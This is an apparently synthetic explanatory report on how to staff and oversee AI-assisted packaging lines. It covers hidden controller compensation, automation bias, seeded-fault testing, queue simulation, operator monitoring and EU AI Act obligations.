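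Evidence from real workplaces is emerging in medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. The doctors were also experienced, and the comparison covered only the three months before and after the AI's introduction, which is shorter than many people would expect skill loss to take.

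### Faults hidden by compensation

A controller can keep the product good while the machine deteriorates, for example by raising the pressure as a glue nozzle clogs. In an invented case, the clean nozzle needs 2 bar, the pump can supply up to 4 bar, and the nozzle loses 3% of its original open area every hour. Flow is assumed to be proportional to the open area times the square root of the pressure.

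| Hours since cleaning | Open area | Pressure | Glue delivered | Pressure margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 bar | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 88% | 2.6 bar | 100% | 71% |
| 8 | 76% | 3.5 bar | 100% | 27% |
| 12 | 64% | 4.0 bar | 91% | 0% |
| 16 | 52% | 4.0 bar | 74% | 0% |

A screen that shows only the amount of glue delivered would look normal for almost ten hours. Then the pump would reach its limit and the cartons would start to weaken, with no apparent cause. An alarm set to sound when half the pressure margin has gone would go off after about six hours, leaving more than three and a half hours in which the operator could clean the nozzle between other calls.

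Projecting the trend in a straight line overestimates the time remaining. A projection from the first four hours puts the pump at its limit after nearly 14 hours, but the pump reaches it before the tenth hour because each further loss of area requires a larger increase in pressure. A display that forecasts the time remaining should therefore use recent readings, and operators should treat its estimate as optimistic.

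Compensation also makes it risky to take over. If the operator distrusts the unusual pressure at hour eight, switches to manual and enters the 2 bar on the recipe sheet, glue delivery immediately falls to 76 percent. A China Airlines Boeing 747 nearly crashed in a similar way in February 1985. One engine lost thrust, and the autopilot held the aircraft steady until it no longer could. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. On a packaging line, manual control should start from the controller's current settings, with the recipe values displayed beside them.

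### Drift and shared sensors

A change of materials can cause the opposite problem, in which the settings look normal but the product is bad. Suppose the controller learned its settings on white cardboard and the plant switches to a brown recycled grade that absorbs more glue. The camera images still show closed flaps. If the controller is also set to save glue, it will keep reducing the amount while the flaps look closed, until they barely hold. Nothing has broken, and the controller is doing what its designers asked, but they did not have it measure the strength of the joint.

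Such drift is hard to notice because each day's settings resemble the previous day's. Operators need to compare current settings with a fixed reference, such as the settings and flap strengths from the day engineers approved the controller for that material. A controller approved only for white cardboard should also return to conservative fixed settings when brown arrives, until somebody has tested it on brown. This reduces output somewhat after each change of material, and it only works if the software receives the material code or can recognise the new board.

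A faulty sensor can mislead both AI systems at once. Suppose line 7's temperature sensor reads six degrees too high. The controller, which aims for 165 degrees, lowers the heat until the sensor reads 165, but the glue is really at 159. The alarm should sound below 160, but it uses the same sensor, so it doesn't go off. The screen shows the wrong temperature too. At Texas City, the level gauge likewise showed what the operator expected to see.

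An independent measurement has to use different equipment and preferably measure something different. Pulling a flap with a spring gauge tests the joint itself, so it would detect the clogged nozzle, the absorbent cardboard and the bad sensor. A second thermometer would detect only the bad sensor. Two AI products from different suppliers may not be independent if they use the same camera or were trained on the same images.

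### Showing effort, margin and uncertainty

A display could reveal hidden compensation by showing how far the controller has moved each setting from its reference and how much room is left before the setting reaches its limit. Six settings on each of eight lines would mean 48 readings, too many for an overview, so the main screen should show only the smallest remaining margin on each line. The operator can open the details for a line when its margin starts to shrink.

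Some experimental evidence supports such displays. Vu and colleagues cite a study of nuclear plant automation in which operators supervised better when they could see which components were running, how they worked and how they interacted. But some explanations may not help. The same review reports that people often don't examine the information that automation gives them, or misinterpret it. The message "Pressure raised 30 percent because glue flow fell" would give the operator something to investigate, while a long list of the variables that influenced the controller probably wouldn't.

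Displaying a system's uncertainty can also direct attention. According to Vu and colleagues, it affects workload, where people look and their situation awareness. On a packaging line, a message that today's cardboard differs from anything in the controller's training data would be a good reason to pull an extra flap. But scheduled checks should go ahead even when confidence is high, since confidence scores can be wrong. If confidence varies by line, the display might counteract system-wide trust, though Foroughi and colleagues did not test this.

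A medical trial suggests that training may not protect people against wrong advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either ordinary advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors who received the errors scored 73 percent for their diagnoses, compared with 85 percent for the others. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to a factory, because the doctors worked from written cases and the flawed advice was wrong half the time. Still, the trial makes it seem less likely that an afternoon's course would protect an operator against plausible but wrong advice from an AI controller. Researchers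 have suggested showing security analysts evidence instead of recommendations. That seems a better approach for operators too, because they then have to make the judgement themselves.

### Practising failures and running lines by hand

Experiencing failures may work better than hearing about them. In the flight simulator, people whose software varied in reliability stayed alert to its mistakes. Those whose software had constant reliability improved after it failed completely but never fully caught up, so one failure is probably not enough. Trainers can give operators this experience without making the AI monitor less reliable, by showing them pictures of real faults it missed and letting them work through a sensor error or a clogged nozzle on a simulator. Months of trouble-free running will also weaken the lesson, so the training needs repeating, and trainers can seed harmless faults to check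 whether it has lasted.

Regular manual operation maintains the operator's control skills. The 1992 report also describes an experiment in which 24 people alternated between manual and automated versions of the same flight tasks in ten-minute blocks. Their performance showed no lasting decline when they returned to manual control. This suggests that switching itself does no lasting harm, but ten minutes of automation is far too short to show whether skill fades. While the automation was running, participants noticed at most half of the small irregularities that the experimenters had built into it.

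At the invented plant, each operator could run one line by hand for 20 minutes every fortnight, well under one percent of working time, while the technician covers the others. The product may be slightly worse then, so the operator should practise on a cheap carton and have a quality inspector check the output. Running a line without faults teaches operators to control it but not to diagnose problems, so they also need the simulated faults. The fortnightly interval is a guess, and the plant should shorten it if operators overshoot the glue temperature or have to look up the procedure.

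### Two people checking the same line

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether adding a second person to check the automation is an effective safeguard. The 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated chemical control room. Software made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, and participants could verify each one by opening two readings while also doing other tasks. Some believed they alone were responsible, while others believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result counted.

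People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and those with a partner checked 85. Checking rose slightly over the session among people working alone and fell slightly among those with a partner. Together, the two partners in a pair checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that the reduced effort can cancel the benefit of the second person. That is stronger than their figures justify. The pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked on average, compared with 32 for a single person, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real gain of that size. The gain was still small for the addition of a second person, because two people who each checked 112 diagnoses independently would have left only about seven unchecked.

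To catch the weak glue on line 7, the plant would do better to give the operator and a quality inspector different tests. The operator could pull flaps on the line every hour, and the inspector could drop a sealed carton from each finished pallet. Each would be solely responsible for a result that the other can't supply, and one test might catch a fault that the other misses.

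## Testing the arrangement and keeping it under review

A staffing plan depends on estimates of how often the lines stop, how long calls take and what the operator will notice. A plant can check these estimates in four steps: review the plan at a desk, simulate it with stop times from the plant's own logs, try it with a second operator standing by, and then add lines one at a time. The first two steps cost little and can eliminate a bad plan before anyone depends on it. At the invented plant, the staffing calculation has already ruled out eight lines for one operator, so the plan to test is four lines.

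### The desk review

*Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes a desk review for chemical plants, usually known by its report number, CRR 348. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned it after noticing that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. The method checks a proposed arrangement for signs that it has too few people to handle a hazardous incident, but it doesn't calculate how many people a plant needs. A plant that fails the review can redistribute tasks or improve its equipment instead of adding staff.

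In the physical assessment, a team checks whether people could detect an incident, diagnose it and make the process safe in time. The team defines a scenario, including where everyone is at the start, and works through eight trees of mostly yes-or-no questions. One tree covers operators who have to leave the console. The team estimates the longest absence and whether an incident could become unrecoverable in that time. If it could, they ask how an alarm would reach the operator, whether that route can fail and whether there is a backup. The arrangement fails the assessment if no alarm would reach the operator.

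The organisational assessment uses eleven "ladders", scales on which each rung describes a standard of practice in an area such as training, fatigue or teamwork. The team starts at the bottom and stops at the first rung that the plant doesn't fully meet, even if it meets some higher ones. Each ladder has a line between acceptable and unacceptable practice. If the technician at the invented plant also covered another hall, and came only when that hall could spare them, the plant would fall below the line on the teamwork ladder. To get above it, the plant would need support staff in the same production area whose job includes helping the operator, and somebody responsible for setting priorities. Brabazon and Conlin left out an overall score because good results on some ladders could hide a bad one.

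Seven scenarios and eleven ladders would take about 16 hours of meetings, at an estimated 45 minutes per scenario and an hour per ladder. The team should include experienced and inexperienced operators from different shifts.

Brabazon and Conlin tried the method at two companies, using only a few scenarios. At one site, it raised the question of how anyone would notice an alarm at night if the lone operator was incapacitated. A separate hazard study had recently found the same problem. This agreement is encouraging, but the trials mainly showed that people could use the method. They provide no evidence that plants that pass have fewer accidents. HSE still calls the report essential guidance on its *Human factors* page about staffing levels. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), a user guide to the method, adds a ladder for automated plant.

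The physical assessment needs changes to suit packaging lines. Few packaging faults become unrecoverable in the sense intended for a chemical plant, so nearly everything would pass. The team should instead ask whether the operator could be away for longer than the response time budget. For crooked labels the answer is yes, so the arrangement passes only if the line stops by itself in time. The assessment's trees are also designed for faults that raise an alarm. Weak glue doesn't raise one, so the team has to add questions about when the next check is due and what happens if the operator skips it.

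A bigger limitation is that the method examines one incident at a time. It covers the possibility of another alarm arriving during the recovery, but it can't show how long calls will queue on an ordinary busy afternoon. The ladders need less adaptation, since poor training and excessive overtime cause similar problems in both industries.

### Replaying the stop log

The plant can simulate the queues using each line's running times and handling times from several weeks of logs. The simulation models one operator who follows the priority rule, walks between lines, refills magazines and does the hourly checks.

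Logged downtime usually includes the wait for the operator, so using it as handling time in the simulation would count waiting twice. The simulation should also measure the time to the next jam in running time, because a line that is already waiting can't jam again. Shared causes, however, must stop all the lines at the same moment.

The plant should simulate its present staffing first. If the simulated waits don't resemble the real ones, the log is probably missing some of the operator's work. Once they match, the plant can simulate the new arrangement and count how often each type of fault waits longer than its time limit, with a separate count for the busiest hour. The results will be optimistic, since the simulated operator never forgets a check or goes to the wrong machine.

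### Seven scenarios for a trial

Rare combinations of faults are unlikely to show up during ordinary observation, so testers have to create them in a trial. The time limits below are for the invented plant.

| Scenario | How to create it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Restart one line after a change of carton while three others run | First cartons are sound, and no fault elsewhere exceeds its budget |
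| Two lines failing together | Jam one line, then trigger a crooked-label alarm on another | Labels corrected or line stopped within 4 minutes |
| Silent fault | Introduce cartons with weak glue | Operator finds them and holds the pallets within 2 hours |
| Alarm flood | Simulate a loss of compressed air, with 16 alarms in a minute | Operator identifies the shared cause within 2 minutes |
| Loss of the AI controller | Switch it off while it is compensating for a clogged nozzle | Operator takes over from the current settings, and the glue still holds |
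| Night shift | Repeat the silent fault and the double failure at 4 a.m. | Same limits as by day |
| Operator away from the screen | Raise an alarm while the operator is clearing a jam in hearing protection | Operator notices within 20 seconds, or the line stops in time |

The alarm flood and the loss of the controller are best tested on a simulator, because on live lines they would spoil product or stop all four lines. The other tests can run on live lines with a second operator standing by. The second operator should leave the ordinary work to the first and step in only at an agreed point, such as 30 seconds before a time budget runs out, and each intervention counts as a failure.

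The second operator's presence can affect the result. The person being tested may try harder because they feel watched, or may check less because they believe they have a partner, as people did in the experiment by Cymek and colleagues. The second operator should therefore stay out of sight where possible. The plant should also test several ordinary operators, not only its best one, and should test some of them late in a shift.

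### Seeded faults

Testing the silent-fault scenario requires planting a fault, because real cases of weak glue occur only about once a week on four lines. A quality inspector could put a short run of empty, badly glued cartons on the line just before a check and record whether the operator reports them.

Seeded cartons could reach a customer, so each needs a hidden mark. The inspector has to count them in and out, and hold the pallets until the counts match. Operators may dismiss a real fault as a test, so they must treat every fault as real. Nobody should seed a fault by disabling a guard or a safety alarm. The AI controller may respond to the bad cartons by changing the settings for good ones, so engineers need to check for this before the test. They also need to remove the test period from the training data so that the controller isn't later trained on false data.

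Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. One seeded run a week would double the frequency of weak glue on four lines, so operators would probably report it more readily. This is useful while seeding continues, but the results will overstate how well operators would do without it.

### How little a small test proves

Suppose operators miss a share p of seeded faults. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that a clean result can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

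p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | True miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an operator misses once in 30 trials, the true miss rate could be about 15 percent. Brabazon and Conlin note that a failure rate of one in 1,000 is exceptional for people doing complex tasks. Demonstrating that rate would take almost 3,000 trials without a miss, so a plant can't realistically prove by testing that an operator is reliable enough to replace a safety function.

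The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty trials with one operator in one week reveal little about other operators or night shifts, so the plant should spread the trials across operators, shifts and weeks.

After the trials, the plant might give an operator two lines, then three, then four, using the same arithmetic to decide how long each step should last. With four lines, crooked labels occur about four times a shift, so it takes about 15 shifts to see 59 cases. If the operator deals with all of them in time, the plant can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of responses would be late. Waiting for 59 natural cases of weak glue would take more than a year, so the plant needs seeded ones.

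### Predicting errors from the operator's behaviour

The control system's logs might show that an operator is struggling before a fault goes unanswered. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, investigated this with 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each faced three incidents of increasing difficulty. Four groups had different levels of support, from a basic alarm system to one with prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI adviser. The logs recorded how quickly people responded, how many alarms occurred, how many they acknowledged and how many plant displays they opened.

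In data from 87 participants, the better of two statistical models correctly classified 89.5 percent of the outcomes as success or error and caught 77.8 percent of the errors. The overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would have been right 72 percent of the time. The difficulty of the incident explains much of the remaining accuracy. Based on the model's estimates, predicting an error in the hardest incident and success in the other two would have been right about 82 percent of the time, without any data on the operator's behaviour.

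The strongest predictor was the number of alarms, counted over the whole incident. But mishandling an incident causes more alarms, so the model was partly detecting errors that had already happened. A factory would need a prediction from the first minute or two. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that their models were static and plan to develop ones that adapt over time.

The AI adviser helped people recover faster in the two easier incidents but made no significant difference to the error rate in the hardest, which included an alarm flood. A plant that tested its AI support only on simple faults could therefore easily overrate it.

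### Consent and surveillance

Amazu and colleagues chose logs because eye trackers and brain sensors are intrusive. Logs don't interrupt the work, but they are still surveillance if a manager can use them to see which operator was slow. The volunteers in the experiment read an information sheet and signed a consent form, and two ethics committees approved the study. Employees can't refuse as freely as volunteers, so European data protection authorities generally regard their consent as an unreliable legal basis, and an employer usually needs another one.

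The plant can reduce the intrusion by comparing shifts, hours and numbers of lines instead of people. Removing names isn't enough when there is only one operator per shift, because anyone with the rota can work out who was on duty. Before collecting the data, managers should agree with the operators or their representatives who may see it, how long the plant will keep it, and that nobody will use it for discipline. The same terms should apply to the results of seeded faults, because operators will warn one another about the tests if a miss can cost someone a bonus.

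### Measures to follow in service

Once the arrangement is in use, a few measures can show whether it still works. The table gives expected values for four lines at the invented plant, without the folded-flap alarms, and the values at which the plant should act.

| Measure | Expected | Fewer lines or a second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, including checks | 57% on average | Above 70% in the busiest regular hour for two weeks |
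| Mean wait before the operator sets off for a stopped line | 1.6 min | Above 3 min for two weeks |
| Ten-minute periods with four or more calls | 3% | Above 10% in a month |
| Alarms answered after the budget has run out | Almost none | Above 5% in a month |
| Glue checks skipped or late | Almost none | Above 5% in a month |
| Seeded faults missed | At most 5% | Four or more of the last 30 |

All of these limits except the utilisation ceiling are judgements, and a plant where mistakes have more serious consequences should set stricter ones. The rule for seeded faults is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. An operator who misses 5 percent of faults on average has a 6 percent chance of missing four or more in 30, while one who misses 20 percent has an 88 percent chance.

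When a measure passes its limit, the plant should first take a line away from the operator or bring in a second operator, and then look for the cause. If the cause is a bad batch of cardboard, the operator can soon go back to four lines. Somebody must have both the authority and the duty to make these staffing changes. At Texas City, for example, BP did not follow a recommendation to add an operator for start-ups.

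### New lines, products and model versions

Brabazon and Conlin define a change in staffing arrangements as anything that could alter the assessment's result, including new equipment or an alarm software upgrade. The plant assesses its present arrangement, then modifies its plan for the change until the planned arrangement's result is at least as good as the present one's. It repeats the assessment within six months of making the change.

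A new line adds calls on the operator, and a new product can change the line speed and therefore the response time budgets. A new version of an AI model is easier to overlook because nothing on the floor looks different, but it may miss different faults even if its overall accuracy is the same. Before installing it, engineers should run it on stored images of past faults and compare the two versions' results for each kind of fault. They can then install it on one line, with extra checks, while the others keep the old version. The count of seeded faults starts again because earlier results came from operators working with different software.

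Six months between reviews is too long if the supplier updates the model every month. The purchase contract should require advance notice of updates and let the plant postpone or reverse them. Small updates can add up to a large change, so engineers should compare each version with the one used in the original trial as well as with its predecessor.

### EU law on oversight and machinery

As of October 2026, EU law sets no maximum number of lines per operator. The closest rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override them and stop them. But it doesn't cover most AI on a packaging line. Under the original Act, AI in machinery was high-risk only if it served a safety purpose and the law required an outside body to assess the product.

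The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed this further. This amending regulation became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply directly, to Section B, where they apply mainly through the law for each type of product. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this should spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

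| AI system | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Controller that sets the glue temperature | No, if it has no safety function |
| Monitor that detects crooked labels | No, if it has no safety function |
| Safety component that detects a person in the palletiser | Not directly; the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| Software that evaluates operators from their behaviour | Probably, from 2 December 2027 |

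The last row falls under the Act's separate rules on employment. According to Mondaq, systems already in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A major new version could therefore bring older software under the rules.

The treatment of machinery was controversial. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt several industries because they were already heavily regulated. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that AI safety components now lack equivalent rules until the Commission acts, and that voluntary standards can't fill the gap. This is a serious concern for a system that detects people, but makes little difference to a glue controller, which the high-risk rules never covered.

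The Machinery Directive still requires manufacturers to minimise operators' fatigue and stress, and one principle it lists is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces it on 20 January 2027, keeps that principle and adds requirements for machines whose behaviour changes through learning. EU health and safety law separately requires employers to train their workers and assess the risks to them.

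The AI Act already requires organisations that use AI, including an ordinary packaging plant, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk level. Caroli describes the amended duty as closer to a requirement to make an effort than to achieve a particular result. Training with missed faults would be a sensible part of that effort.
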